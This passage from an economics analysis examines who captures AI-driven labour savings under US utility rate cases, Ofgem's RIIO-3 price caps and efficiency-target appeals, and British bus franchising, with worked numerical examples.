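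Cost-of-service regulation may also help the AI supplier, because a utility that can soon pass a higher charge on to customers has little reason to fight it. *Do Markets Reduce Costs?*, by Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram, cites a 1975 argument by the economist Wallace Hendricks that utilities bargain harder over wages when they would keep the savings than when customers will pay. The same should be true of software contracts, so a supplier would do best to renew just before a test year.

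### Turning a saving into new equipment

Customers may not see a lower bill even after the rate case. When operating costs fall, a utility can invest more capital, on which shareholders earn a return, without raising its revenue requirement. A commission concerned mainly about rising bills may allow this.

If the 7% average return in the example comes from 9.5% on shareholders' half of the capital and 4.5% on lenders' half, each $100 of new equipment adds $11.26 to the first year's revenue requirement: $7 of return, $3 of depreciation and $1.26 of tax on the shareholders' profit. At that rate, the $10 million saving pays for about $89 million of equipment with no change in the bill.

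| $ million a year | Before AI | Next rate case, no new equipment | Next rate case, $89 million of new equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | 600 | 590 | 590 |
| Depreciation | 200 | 200 | 202.7 |
| Taxes | 100 | 100 | 101.1 |
| Return on capital | 280 | 280 | 286.2 |
| **Revenue requirement** | **1,180** | **1,170** | **1,180** |

Most of the $10 million pays for the equipment and the ordinary cost of financing it, so shareholders have not captured the whole sum. If they would have supplied the money for 7.5%, the other two percentage points of their return are rent, worth about $0.9 million a year. Customers have gained equipment instead of a lower bill, and the value of that trade to them depends on whether they needed the equipment.

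Cicala (2022), in *Restructuring the Rate Base*, found signs that electricity companies expanded their regulated networks after selling their power stations. Around 2000, many American states made the companies sell these stations, which then became cheaper to run, but the companies' transmission and distribution lines stayed under cost-of-service regulation. Cicala compared 41 companies that sold plants with similar companies nearby that did not. Nine years after the sale, the average seller owned $450 million (9.5%) more network capital than it otherwise would have. Nearly all of the increase was in local distribution.

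At the example's rates, that capital would add about $50 million a year to customers' bills, which is under 3% of the average seller's 1997 revenue but enough to absorb a modest saving. Lower costs may not have been the main reason for the spending, because the sellers also had cash to invest from selling their power stations and fewer places to invest it. Cicala doesn't judge whether the new lines were worth having.

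MarketBeat reports that Exelon wants to save an additional $350 million on operations and maintenance in 2027 and to invest $41.7 billion over four years. At a yearly cost of $11.26 per $100 of equipment, the saving would cover about $3.1 billion of equipment, or 7% of the planned investment. Exelon still expects its running costs to grow by up to 2% a year, so the saving would only slow the rise in bills. The savings target covers running costs in general, and AI may account for little of it.

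PG&E's AI tool for connection planners, described earlier, would be a smaller case. If the full $30 million over two years came out of payroll, the savings of $15 million a year would let PG&E add about $133 million of equipment without raising bills.

### Why a utility may prefer capital to labour

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson explained why a regulated company might want more capital than it needs. Let R be its revenue, W its operating costs, K its capital, s the return the regulator allows and k the return investors require. The regulator sets revenue so that R − W = s × K. The company's profit above its cost of capital is then

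R − W − kK = (s − k) × K

If s is greater than k, this profit grows with every dollar of approved capital. Saving on wages doesn't increase it, because lower operating costs mean lower revenue.

A utility can replace workers with AI by subscribing to a service or by owning the equipment. Suppose a subscription costs $5 million a year, while an in-house system that does the same work costs $40 million and lasts ten years. At the example's rates, customers would pay $7.3 million for the in-house system in its first year and an average of $5.8 million a year over its life. Shareholders would earn a rent of $0.4 million on the in-house system in the first year but nothing on the subscription once it is in the operating costs, so the utility has a reason to choose the more expensive option. Knowledge Problem points out that the same bias works against digital tools that fit more electricity through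 existing lines.

Averch and Johnson's formula leaves out regulatory lag, the delay before rates are reset to match costs, which counteracts the bias towards owning assets. Between rate cases, the company keeps whatever it saves by choosing the cheaper option. Shortening the lag gives customers the savings sooner but also strengthens the bias.

The size of the bias depends on the gap between s and k, and k is hard to observe. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimated k for shareholders' capital in several ways, using rate cases from 1980 to 2022. Their main method, the capital asset pricing model, adds a premium for risk to the interest rate on safe government debt. Over the past three decades, allowed returns were between one and five percentage points above most of their estimates. They put the excess cost to customers at $7 billion a year, or about $20 for each American, with a range of $3 billion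 to $11 billion.

A one-point increase in the gap was associated with 3% to 4% more capital (2% to 4% in Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's 2026 version) and no clear change in operating costs. Averch and Johnson predicted this pattern, but a commission that wanted more investment might also have raised the allowed return to get it. Either way, most of the $7 billion comes from excess returns on capital that companies would have owned anyway.

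Commissions may also allow utilities higher returns when other costs fall, but the evidence is weak. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's statistical results imply that when the wholesale cost of energy halves, the allowed return is about 0.2 percentage points further above bond yields. Their text describes a far larger effect, but they appear to have misread a logarithm. A labour saving would reduce total costs much less than a halving of wholesale energy prices, so its effect on allowed returns is probably negligible.

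The industry rejects the charge of excessive profit. Caruso (2026), a former head of the US Energy Information Administration, argues in *Jigar Shah blames the wrong target for rising electricity bills* that utility returns have been trending down. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis also find that allowed returns have fallen slightly since 1980, but the cost of capital fell much further, so falling returns don't rule out excessive profit. A stronger reply would be that their data end in 2022, as a long period of very low interest rates was ending, so the gap may be smaller now.

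Aaronson (2026) argues instead, in *Don't gut the utility model just as we need it most*, that lower returns would not reduce bills and would make the grid more fragile. The possible reduction is indeed small, at $20 a person. The warning about the grid is harder to assess because British regulators have allowed returns up to four percentage points lower and still attracted investment, but in a market that differs from America's in many ways.

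*Affordability concerns drive momentum for performance-based ratemaking* (Trabish, 2026) reports that Michigan is among the states considering changes to rate cases and utility profits. Commissions approved 64% of the money that utilities requested in rate increases over the past five years, up from 52% over the previous 20 years, according to PowerLines (2026), a group that campaigns for changes to utility regulation.

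### What commissions did with the 2017 tax cut

In December 2017, Congress cut the federal tax rate on company profits from 35% to 21%. Utilities' prices included tax at the old rate. To leave shareholders with $100 of profit, a utility had to collect $153.85 before the cut and only $126.58 after it. If its prices had stayed the same, it could have kept the difference.

State commissions acted on the tax cut before the next round of rate cases. By mid-January 2018, nearly half the states had opened inquiries, according to The Brattle Group's *Brattle Economists Outline Implications of New Tax Law for Regulated Utilities*. A list from the Senate Finance Committee (2018) shows that Michigan ordered 13 utilities to explain by 19 January how they would pass on the saving. In May, Pennsylvania ordered 17 utilities to put monthly credits on customers' bills, totalling more than $320 million a year.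 Arizona's commission had passed on $189 million by August. The Pennsylvania and Arizona figures come from commission announcements quoted by Americans for Tax Reform, a campaign group that used such figures to defend the tax cut.

Utilities also owed customers part of the tax they had collected in advance. Tax law lets companies deduct the cost of new equipment sooner than regulators count it, so utilities had been collecting tax from customers years before they owed it to the government. If a company had collected $35 for a future tax bill that would now be $21, it owed customers $14. These debts came to about $90 billion across the industry, according to a Utility Dive report quoted by Americans for Tax Reform. EEI's *The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act* (2018), a guide from the electricity companies' trade association, explains that the companies did not have this money in cash and would return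 it over time, on a schedule that varied by state.

Some of the savings did not lower customers' bills. Bedard's *$3 billion payoff* (2018) counted about $3 billion in savings across 101 electricity, gas and water companies, but that total included companies that had absorbed the cost of expansion instead of charging customers for it. Montana let its utility propose how to use the money for customers' benefit, and Fox Business' *Tax Reform Surprise* suggested that companies elsewhere might spend some of it on energy access or safety. These arrangements openly make the same exchange of savings for investment.

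None of these figures gives a pass-through rate, because they don't compare what customers received with the full tax saving. But utility customers clearly did better than French restaurant customers, who got about 14% of a VAT cut after 30 months. Investors seem to have expected utility customers to get much of the saving. Utility shares did not rise with the rest of the market, although higher interest rates were also holding them back. An analyst told Utility Dive that most of the tax cut would go to customers.

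The tax cut is a close analogy for how the pricing rule works, but it is a poor guide to how quickly customers would see a saving from AI. A commission could calculate the tax saving from the company's accounts. Taking all of it from the company did not discourage any effort, because the company had done nothing to earn it. An AI saving is harder to measure, and the company has to work to achieve it.

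### Power stations that left regulation

The power stations that American states removed from cost-of-service regulation offer a test with real labour savings. Fabrizio and colleagues studied large fossil-fuel plants over the years 1981 to 1999. For the same output, investor-owned plants in states that eventually opened their electricity markets cut staff and other non-fuel costs by 3% to 5% relative to investor-owned plants in other states. The cut was 6% to 12% relative to plants owned by public bodies and cooperatives, which the reforms barely affected.

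Much of this happened before any competition began. Companies started to economise when they saw the reforms coming, and many states had frozen prices or stopped hearing new rate cases, so the companies could keep what they saved. This suggests that companies had missed some labour savings under ordinary cost-of-service regulation.

Customers don't appear to have gained. MacKay and Mercadal (2022), in *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices*, followed electricity from generators to final customers between 1994 and 2016, and compared companies in deregulated states with similar ones elsewhere. The marginal cost of generation fell in the deregulated states, but prices rose. Between 2000 and 2016, the gap between the retail price and that marginal cost widened by $15 per megawatt-hour, or 19% of the 1999 price. About $9 came from the wholesale market, where a few generators often faced little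 competition and customers could not easily use less. Since the gap also includes the cost of wires, part of the other $6 may be the extra network investment that Cicala found.

Other economists interpret the price history differently. Knowledge Problem's *Have Electricity Prices Risen Due to Market Power?* reports Jim Bushnell's observation that, without California, price increases in the reformed states look much like those elsewhere. Earlier work by Bushnell and Severin Borenstein attributed most of the difference to natural gas, which affects market prices more than regulated ones. MacKay and Mercadal reply that the gap kept growing in the second half of their study period, even though gas became cheaper. That is a good reply on gas, but the $15 figure is still uncertain because of California's effect.

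Even a much smaller price increase would outweigh the labour saving. Judging by Fabrizio and colleagues' averages, plants in states that later reformed spent roughly $5.70 per megawatt-hour on staff and other non-fuel costs in 1985, so a 5% cut is worth less than 30 cents and a 12% cut less than 70. The reforms changed the pricing rule and the plants' costs together, so the price increase does not show what an AI saving would do under unchanged rules. But a state that freed prices to encourage automation could cost its customers many times what the automation saved.

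## British price caps and the dispute over AI efficiency targets

An American utility keeps a saving until its next rate case, whose date nobody knows in advance, while Britain set the date of its price reviews ahead of time. When the government privatised British Telecom in 1984, it adopted a formula that the economist Stephen Littlechild had proposed the year before. Each year the company could raise its prices by inflation minus X, where X was a number the regulator set for several years ahead. With inflation at 5% and X at 3%, prices could rise by 2%. If the company cut its costs faster than the regulator expected, it kept the difference until the next review.

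The government later applied the same idea to gas, water and electricity, and some fare formulas contain a similar productivity term. The regulator has to choose X before anyone knows how much the company can save, and a bad guess can be expensive, as it was in electricity regulation in the 1990s.

### Who gained from the job cuts of the 1990s?

Until 1990 the state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) produced nearly all the electricity in England and Wales. The government then broke it up, and within a few years the two largest private generators, National Power and PowerGen, had shed more than half their staff. Newbery and Pollitt (1997), in *The Restructuring and Privatisation of Britain's CEGB*, estimated that the reform permanently cut costs by about 5%, equivalent to an extra 40% return on the assets. Producers gained more than the entire saving, while customers and the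 government lost.

The generators sold their electricity in a wholesale market with few competitors, so that result is weak evidence about price caps. The regional companies that distributed and supplied electricity did have capped prices. Domah and Pollitt (2001), in *The Restructuring and Privatisation of Electricity Distribution and Supply Businesses in England and Wales*, found that privatising these companies produced large net benefits but spread them unevenly. Customers were worse off in the early years and began to gain only around 2000, a decade after the sale.

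The first caps were loose enough to let some regional companies raise their distribution charges by 2.5% a year more than inflation. In 1994 Littlechild, by then the electricity regulator, ordered cuts of 11% to 17% and set X at 2 for the following years. A few months later one of the companies, Northern Electric, promised its shareholders roughly £500 million to fight off a takeover. Littlechild learned more about the company's spare money from the takeover battle than he had from his own review, so he reopened the review, cut charges by another 10% to 13% and raised X to 3.

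In 1997 a new Labour government took back some of the gains through a windfall tax on the privatised utilities. It valued each company at nine times its average yearly profit in the first four years after the sale, subtracted the sale price and took 23% of the difference. A company sold for £1 billion that then made £200 million a year would have owed £184 million. The tax raised about £5.2 billion, and the government spent most of it helping unemployed people into work. Taxpayers therefore recovered money that customers had paid, and the people who owned the shares in 1997 paid the tax even if earlier owners had sold at a profit.

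These cases resemble AI in that much of the saving came from employing fewer people and regulators badly underestimated it. But the state-owned companies had probably employed far more people than they needed. Gas networks have been privately owned since 1986, so they should have less slack.

### How a modern cap divides a saving

Ofgem's current caps cover gas distribution, gas transmission and electricity transmission from April 2026 to March 2031. The companies submitted spending plans in December 2024, and Ofgem reviewed them for a year before setting allowances in its *RIIO-3 Final Determinations* (2025). Each allowance covers total expenditure, or totex, which combines running costs and investment. A company that underspends gets the same reward whether it saves on wages or on equipment. This weakens the incentive that American utilities have to buy a machine when a software subscription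 would do.

The economics consultancy Oxera (2025) calculated that Ofgem allowed companies in the three sectors 85% of the baseline totex they requested. In gas distribution, Ofgem's engineers review the planned work, and a statistical model predicts what an efficient company would spend given the size of its network. If a company's costs are above that benchmark, Ofgem lowers its allowance towards the benchmark, a reduction known as the catch-up challenge. Cadent says in its *Notice of Appeal* (2026) that it has spent the past few years closing its efficiency gap with the other gas distributors.

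The 1% a year for ongoing efficiency comes on top of catch-up. Ofgem also adjusts allowances for "real price effects", the difference between changes in input prices, such as wages, and general inflation.

To divide a saving between the company and its customers, let A be the net amount the company saves over the period, T the amount the efficiency target deducts in advance and f the sharing factor, the fraction of any underspend or overspend that falls to the company. If nothing else moves spending away from the allowance, then

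company's gain = f × (A − T)

customers' gain = T + (1 − f) × (A − T)

In this example, a company would have an allowance of £100 million a year without an efficiency target. A 1% target deducts £1 million in the first year, £1.99 million in the second and £4.90 million in the fifth, for a total of £14.8 million over the five years. If AI lowers the company's costs by 3% a year, net of payments to the AI supplier, the total saving is £43.2 million, which leaves £28.4 million to share after the deductions. The table uses a sharing factor of 39%, the current one in gas transmission, and also shows results for a lower target and for an AI system that saves less than expected.

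| £ million over five years | AI saves 3% a year, target 1% | AI saves 3% a year, target 0.5% | AI saves 0.5% a year, target 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net saving | 43.2 | 43.2 | 7.5 |
| Deducted in advance | 14.8 | 7.5 | 14.8 |
| Left to share | 28.4 | 35.8 | −7.4 |
| Company's gain before tax | 11.1 | 14.0 | −2.9 |
| Customers' gain | 32.1 | 29.3 | 10.3 |

Customers receive 74% of the saving in the first case and more than 100% of it in the last, where the company pays the excess.

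Halving the target reduces the advance deduction by £7.4 million, but customers lose only £2.9 million because they get 61% of the difference back through sharing. That loss is the same however much the company saves. Raising the sharing factor from 39% to 50% would cost customers £3.1 million in the first case, about as much as halving the target from 1% to 0.5%, but the sharing factor has attracted much less argument.

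The sharing factor also gives the company less reason to resist price increases from its AI supplier. If the supplier raises its charge by £1 during the period, the company pays only 39 pence of the increase and its customers pay the rest. An analyst should therefore check the software contract as well as the efficiency target.

### What happens at the next reset

Customers get a larger share of the saving over a longer period. Suppose the company finds no further savings after 2031, its costs stay £14.1 million a year lower, as in the fifth year, and Ofgem lowers the next allowance by the same amount. The saving over ten years is then £113.9 million, and the company's £11.1 million is just under 10% of that, before discounting.

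But a fixed end date gives the company a reason to delay savings. With a sharing factor of 39%, a lasting saving of £1 million a year earns the company £1.95 million if it starts on the first day of a five-year cap, but only £390,000 if it starts a year before the reset. By waiting that year, the company could collect the £1.95 million under the next cap, provided Ofgem had not already allowed for the saving. Ofgem reduces this problem in gas distribution by basing each company's allowance partly on the other companies' costs. Britain has only one gas transmission network, so Ofgem has no close domestic comparison for it.

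The £14.8 million in the example may also be too low. The gas distributors point out that Ofgem applies the 1% from 2024, before the cap begins. If two years of reductions have accumulated by then, the five allowances fall by about £24.5 million in total.

### Where the 1% came from

Ofgem's consultants, Grant Thornton, examined past productivity growth in industries whose work resembles that of energy networks. They measured total factor productivity, which compares output with labour, equipment and other inputs combined. Results ranged from −1.0% to 4.2% a year, depending on the method, the industries and the years. The consultants narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 1.3%. They also saw parallels between AI and the computing boom of 1997 to 2007, when productivity grew quickly.

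The midpoint of that range is 0.7%, but Ofgem made 0.7% the bottom of its own range, which had a midpoint of 1%. On the example's £100 million a year, this change deducts an extra £4.4 million in advance and leaves customers £1.7 million better off after sharing.

Britain's gas distributors (Cadent, Northern Gas Networks, SGN and Wales & West Utilities) had each proposed an efficiency target of 0.5%. Their consultants, Economic Insight, had estimated a range of 0.2% to 0.8%. In their *Joint Reply to GEMA's Response* (2026), addressed to the authority that governs Ofgem, the companies complain that Ofgem treated figures near the top of the networks' ranges as the lowest plausible value.

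Much of the dispute concerns which years to count. Total factor productivity in Britain's market economy grew an average of 1.5% a year between 1996 and 2008, and not at all between 2008 and 2024. Ofgem gives complete business cycles equal weight and says exceptional events, including Brexit, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, distorted the recent one. Cadent, NGN, SGN and WWU reply that Grant Thornton's data stop in 2019, before the pandemic and the war. They regard more than 15 years of slow growth as a lasting change. Even Ofgem's consultants found growth of just 0.1% a year after 2008, so the companies have the better case on the past data alone, though those data can't show whether AI will end the slowdown.

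Ofgem also cited the wrong kind of productivity forecast in support of its 1% target. The figure it used, 1.06% a year from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's independent forecaster, was for labour productivity, or output per hour worked. That measure rises when a company replaces workers with expensive equipment, even if total costs stay the same. The corrected forecast of total factor productivity growth for 2026 to 2030 was 0.58%. Ofgem admits the mistake but calls it immaterial because forecasts were one factor among many. The correction matters particularly for AI because output per hour excludes most of what a company spends on AI to save those hours.

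Ofgem correctly says that forecasts are uncertain and change often, but the distributors note that the OBR's recent errors have almost all been overestimates.

### Is the AI gain already in the figures?

Among its other reasons for going above 0.7%, Ofgem argued that networks have more to gain from data and digital technology than other industries because they are less digitally advanced. The distributors say this counts the same gains twice. Grant Thornton's comparison industries include information and communications, which has a greater weight in the comparison than computing has in the networks' own costs. The distributors also say the catch-up benchmark already reflects the savings from IT investment that companies expected in their business plans.

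The way productivity is measured raises a similar problem. Growth looks faster when economists measure it on value added, which is output minus purchased goods and services. If purchases make up half the value of output, a 0.5% productivity gain measured on total output becomes a 1% gain measured on value added. Both sides accept total output as the main measure because the target applies to totex, which includes purchases, but Ofgem still cited value added as one reason for choosing a higher figure.

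The distributors also say that Ofgem has produced no evidence that networks are behind comparable industries in digital technology. They point to the OBR's forecast of slow growth overall, even with a gain of 0.2% from AI. The forecast dates from November 2025, though, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

Ofgem claims more broadly that networks can outperform the economy because a price control gives them predictable revenue and lets managers concentrate on costs. It concedes that this can't continue in the long run. Grant Thornton suggested it might last for a while because even the best gas network may lag behind the best firms elsewhere and could catch up. The distributors answer that decades of private ownership and cost incentives should have removed any such gap. Their consultants, NERA, say the energy supply sector did worse than the wider economy between 2008 and 2019, but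 Grant Thornton says this result depends heavily on the starting year.

Spending records don't settle the dispute either. Cadent (2025) accused regulators of "systematically and consistently" setting efficiency targets too high. If the targets were too high, most companies would probably overspend, yet some gas distributors forecast underspends for the period that ended in March 2026. The companies reply, fairly, that an underspend can have many causes. A network can underspend by postponing work, for example, without using AI or becoming more efficient.

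A more demanding target does not give companies a stronger financial incentive to improve productivity, although Ofgem argued that it does. A company with a 39% sharing factor keeps 39 pence of each extra £1 it saves whether the target is 0.5% or 1%. The sharing factor provides the incentive, as the consultancy Frontier Economics argued on behalf of the distributors, while the target mainly moves money between the company and its customers. Fear of missing a target might still make managers work harder, but Ofgem would need evidence for that.

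### The case for a higher target

Citizens Advice thinks a 1% efficiency target is too low. It argues that a regulated network should innovate faster than a competitive firm because customers pay for many of its experiments through two funds, the Network Innovation Allowance and the Strategic Innovation Fund. Customers also bear much of the loss if an experiment fails. Gas networks don't compete for the same households, so they share what they learn, and a tool that customers pay one company to develop can cut costs at the others.

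The estimate should include this money. If customers had paid £5 million to develop the AI system in the worked example, their gain would fall from £32.1 million to £27.1 million. The company's £11.1 million would also be harder to defend as a reward for taking a risk.

The consumer body's evidence on AI comes largely from consultants:

- McKinsey reported that AI scheduling raised field productivity and reduced waste by 20% to 30% in a utility pilot.
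- Another McKinsey project shortened construction schedules by up to 20%.
- Boston Consulting Group found that digital twins, computer models of physical networks, can raise the productivity of capital by 15%.

These firms sell advice on such projects, and none of the percentages is comparable with a yearly cut in totex. Suppose field labour accounts for 20% of a network's totex and scheduling software lets each crew do 25% more work. The same work then takes 20% fewer hours, which saves 4% of totex, or about 0.8% a year if the change takes five years. One successful project could therefore meet most of a 1% annual target, before counting the cost of the software. The company would save this money only if it stopped paying for the freed hours. Each project can make this cut only once, so the network would need others to keep reducing totex at the same rate.

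Wales & West argued that a business built on pipes has less scope for AI than one built on information, such as a bank. Citizens Advice draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that banks have already automated much of their work while gas networks are only starting. Either could be right about the rate of growth, but a comparison with banks doesn't show how much office work and travel a gas network can remove, which depends on its payroll.

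The companies' projects don't provide an answer yet. Cadent expects its leakage analytics platform to bring financial benefits of £2.86 billion by 2050, but some of that presumably comes from losing less gas, and 2050 is long after the current cap ends. Under Ofgem's guidance, companies leave future efficiency gains out of the costs in their business plans. They then apply an overall percentage from their consultants, so the plans contain no estimate based on each project's expected savings. Citizens Advice asked the appeal panel to request one. Such an estimate would be the most useful missing evidence, although the companies would have a strong reason to keep the figures low.

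Citizens Advice also doubts that missing a target would leave investors with too low a return. It says Ofgem used an outdated figure that overstated the risk of owning a network, and so allowed shareholders too high a return. It adds that in 2024 Iberdrola paid 1.6 times the value of the regulated assets for an 88% stake in Electricity North West, a distributor. A generous return may well be a rent, but it would exist without AI, so counting it as part of the AI saving would make automation look more profitable than it is.

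### What the appeals decided

All the gas distributors appealed to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), and GEMA (2026) noted in its defence that none of the electricity or gas transmission companies did. Cadent, Northern Gas Networks and SGN had already challenged the ongoing efficiency target in the previous round, according to the CMA's *Summary of final determination* (2021). The CMA concluded then that a target should be "stretching but achievable", and warned that giving too little weight to the years after 2008 could make it too high.

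On 14 August 2026 the CMA provisionally sided with Ofgem. Its *Energy Licence Modification Appeals 2026 Summary of provisional determinations* (2026) found that the regulator was not wrong in its treatment of the productivity slowdown, the data and forecasts, or the qualitative evidence, whether taken separately or together. It also rejected SGN's complaint about the statistical model behind the company's allowance.

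In an energy appeal, the CMA decides whether the regulator went wrong on one of five legal grounds, such as an error of fact or a failure to give its duties proper weight, rather than making the whole decision again. The High Court had recently held that the panel must assess that weight itself, while showing the regulator some deference and asking whether the companies' alternative is "materially better". The provisional finding that Ofgem was "not wrong" therefore supports its right to choose 1%, but is much weaker evidence that gas networks can actually save 1% a year.

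The CMA issued its final determinations on 29 October and published the public version on 5 November. Its official case page, *Energy licence modification appeals 2026* (2026), gives those dates but not the result. Unless the panel changed its mind after August, the 1% stands. If it switched to the companies' 0.5%, customers in the worked example would get £29.3 million instead of £32.1 million.

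Water companies had more success with a similar argument. Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, had also assumed 1% a year, and five companies asked the CMA to review their price limits. In water disputes the CMA sets the price control afresh, so it can choose a different figure. It provisionally chose 0.7%, which Oxera contrasted with Ofgem's decision to keep 1%.

The CMA had issued its final water decision by March 2026, when Ofwat's *Response to CMA's PR24 final redeterminations* (2026) said the regulator would consider it in the next price review. In passages that Cadent, NGN, SGN and WWU quote from the decision, the CMA gives two reasons to go below the provisional 0.7%: the long productivity slowdown, which had also affected the water industry and its suppliers, and lower official forecasts. The gas companies cite no final percentage and call their point "directional only".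 The CMA also says in these passages that total factor productivity is a better guide to this kind of target than output per hour, which supports the companies on the forecasting mistake.

The CMA could prefer 0.7% for water and provisionally accept 1% for gas without contradicting itself because the legal tests differ. The water decision is better evidence of the most likely rate of productivity growth, since there the CMA had to choose its own figure. But it was estimating what efficient companies in general could achieve, and a particular network with a working AI system could save much more. Ofgem declined to tie its target to independent forecasts, partly because it would then have to change the target whenever the forecasts changed. If AI improves faster than anyone allowed for, gas network customers will receive their part of the extra saving through the sharing factor until March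 2031.

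## Franchised buses and railways

The owner of a gas network keeps its monopoly from one price review to the next, but a bus or train operator can lose its monopoly when its contract ends, because the contracting authority can then invite other firms to bid. How much of a labour saving the operator keeps therefore depends mainly on how long its contract has left and whether any rival can make the same saving.

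### Gross-cost and net-cost contracts

Under a gross-cost contract, the authority keeps the fares and pays the operator a fee for running the service. Under a net-cost contract, the operator keeps the fares and either receives a subsidy or pays the authority for the right to run the route. The detailed terms vary widely between cities, according to SSATP's *Form of service contracting*, guidance from an African transport policy programme.

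If the fee or subsidy is fixed, the operator keeps any saving until the contract ends, so it has an incentive to cut costs. ITDP's *BRT Operating Contract Types*, part of a guide to rapid bus systems, lists a weak incentive to improve efficiency among the drawbacks of gross-cost contracts. That criticism is fair about attracting passengers, since the operator earns nothing extra from a fuller bus, but not about cutting costs. The incentive to cut costs disappears only if the authority reimburses whatever the operator spends. Most British passenger trains have run on roughly those terms since the pandemic ended the old franchises in 2020, and the government is now taking the operators into public ownership. Savings on those trains therefore go almost directly to the Treasury.

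The two contracts differ more in how they affect the amount of service. Suppose automation cuts the cost of a bus hour from £60.45 to £48.45, as in the first section, and an extra evening hour would bring in £52 in fares. Under a net-cost contract that lets the operator set the timetable, the extra hour would have lost £8.45 before automation but makes a profit of £3.55 afterwards, so the operator adds it. Under a gross-cost contract, the operator adds the hour only if the authority orders it.

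When the contract ends, competing bidders should ask the authority for a lower fee or a smaller subsidy, or offer it a larger payment. The authority may not get the full saving from the first new contract, though. According to World Bank slides on transport contracts, bidders who are unsure of their future costs will use high estimates, so the authority may pay more than it needs to. A firm bidding to run driverless buses for the first time would have good reason to be cautious.

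### Can bidding replace regulation?

The economist Harold Demsetz argued in *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968) that a service can have a single supplier without monopoly prices. Many firms can compete for the right to be that supplier, and if each bids the price it would charge customers, the winning price should fall to about the cost of the service. The argument requires several bidders who don't collude and who can all buy what they need at market prices.

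Who gains depends on what the firms bid. An authority could instead sell the monopoly to the highest bidder. Taxpayers would then receive the monopoly profit, but customers would still pay the monopoly price. The table applies both kinds of auction to the earlier example, in which the firm faces the demand line P = 100 − Q and its unit cost falls from £40 to £30.

| | Highest payment to the authority wins | Lowest price to customers wins |
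|---|---|---|
| Price before and after the saving | £70, then £65 | £40, then £30 |
| Authority's income | £900, then £1,225 | None |
| Consumer surplus | £450, then £612.50 | £1,800, then £2,450 |
| Public's total gain from the saving | £487.50 | £650 |

In both auctions, competition leaves the operator with no more than an ordinary return. The public gains more from the second auction because its lower price attracts more customers.

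Oliver Williamson replied in 1976, in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, that holding the auction is easier than managing the contract afterwards. The parties to a long contract can't foresee every change in costs or technology, so the authority ends up negotiating with the winner much as a regulator would. His example was cable television in Oakland, California, where the winning firm had offered a basic service for $1.70 a month. It fell behind schedule, and the city relaxed the terms rather than start again. By the time a contract comes up for renewal, the incumbent also has trained staff, equipment that a rival would have to buy or replace, and detailed knowledge of the costs.

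Williamson's objection is weaker for ordinary buses than for cable television, because an operator that loses its contract can drive its buses to another city. Driverless buses may be harder to move. The incumbent may have mapped every stop and junction, fitted out the depot and obtained safety approval for those roads. *Maintaining competition in recurrent procurement contracts* (Iossa and Waterson, 2019), a study of London buses, names three possible sources of incumbent advantage: learning on the job, the unrecoverable cost of entering the market, and the authority's cost of switching. Automation could increase all three. An authority can limit the advantage by owning the depot and requiring the operator to hand over its maps and safety records when the contract ends.

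### What British buses show

Britain has tried both bidding and free entry for bus routes. London's transport authority began inviting bids for individual routes in 1985, and its successor, Transport for London (TfL), still does, mostly with gross-cost contracts. Outside London, the Transport Act 1985 let operators choose their own routes and fares from October 1986, and councils could pay for services that no operator would run commercially.

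Over roughly the next decade, the real cost of running a bus for a kilometre fell by more than a third, in London and elsewhere. Publicly and privately owned operators that competed for London routes up to 1993 had similar costs, so competition probably mattered more than ownership. Outside London, much of the saving went to taxpayers through lower subsidies, and some paid for extra services. Fares there rose faster than inflation and passenger numbers fell. London, where the authority still controlled fares and routes, kept its passengers much better.

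Lower pay accounted for some of the saving. Many operators hired drivers on worse terms, especially for the new minibus services, and bus drivers' earnings fell behind those of other workers. If labour was 70% of costs, pay would have had to fall by 57% to explain a 40% fall in costs by itself, and it fell by far less. If pay ended up 10% to 20% lower than it would otherwise have been, that accounts for 7 to 14 of the 40 percentage points, or between a sixth and a third of the saving. The rest must have come from getting more work out of each employee, running smaller vehicles, cutting maintenance and office staff, and paying less for fuel.

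The wage cuts make franchising an imperfect analogy for AI, because paying a driver less transfers money from the driver to someone else, while a driverless bus frees the driver to do other work. The evidence on bidding is more relevant to AI, because an authority needs competing bids to recover either kind of saving.

Amaral, Saussier and Yvrande-Billon (2013), in *Expected Number of Bidders and Winning Bids*, examined 806 London tenders and found that routes with more bidders cost less to run. The same was true of routes where firms could have expected more bidders. Some routes may attract more bidders because they are easier to run, so this relationship may overstate how much an extra bidder lowers costs.

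Competition for local bus contracts can be weak outside London. routeone's *Competition delivers falling prices for bus service tenders* (2017) reported a survey of local authorities there in which contracts drew an average of 2.9 bids and nearly a third drew only one. The figures are old, and only 73 of the 130 authorities replied. An operator that expects to remain the only bidder has little reason to pass its cost savings on to the authority.

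### A driverless network before and after re-tendering

A hypothetical bus network costs £20 million a year to run under a fixed-fee contract, and drivers account for half of that. Automation cuts driver costs by 60%, or £6 million, but the automated system costs £2.5 million a year. The net saving is £3.5 million, or 17.5% of the original cost. If the network originally cost £60.45 per bus hour, the saving is about £10.60 an hour, a little less than the £12 in the first section.

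If the contract has four years left, the operator keeps £3.5 million a year until it ends. If several firms can then offer the same technology, competition transfers the whole saving to the authority. The formula for American utilities between rate cases applies here too. At a 5% discount rate, the operator's share of a permanent saving is

1 − 1.05^−4 = 17.7%

The permanent saving is worth £70 million today, of which the operator gets £12.4 million and the authority £57.6 million.

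On most large networks, contracts end at different times. If all the contracts last five years, their end dates are evenly spread, and every operator automates today, operators together keep about 11% of the lasting value. With seven-year contracts, they keep about 15%.

After the new contract starts, the authority has £3.5 million a year to use. It could cut its subsidy by that amount or buy 21% more service for the original £20 million. If passengers pay £12 million a year in fares, it could instead cut fares by 29% without needing any new passengers. The operator's share is the same in each case, but cheaper fares help existing passengers, more buses help people whose current service is poor, and a lower subsidy helps taxpayers, including those who never take the bus.

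If only one bidder has the technology, its rivals still need £20 million a year, so it can win by bidding £19.9 million when its own cost is £16.5 million. The authority gains £100,000 a year and the operator keeps £3.4 million. If the advantage lasts through the current four years and the seven-year contract that follows, the operator keeps about 41% of the lasting value. If the advantage never ends, the operator keeps nearly all of it.

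The second-best bidder usually determines how much the authority gains. If a rival has a less effective system that saves £2 million a year, it can bid £18 million. The leading firm must bid just below that to win, so the authority gains £2 million and the winner keeps £1.5 million.

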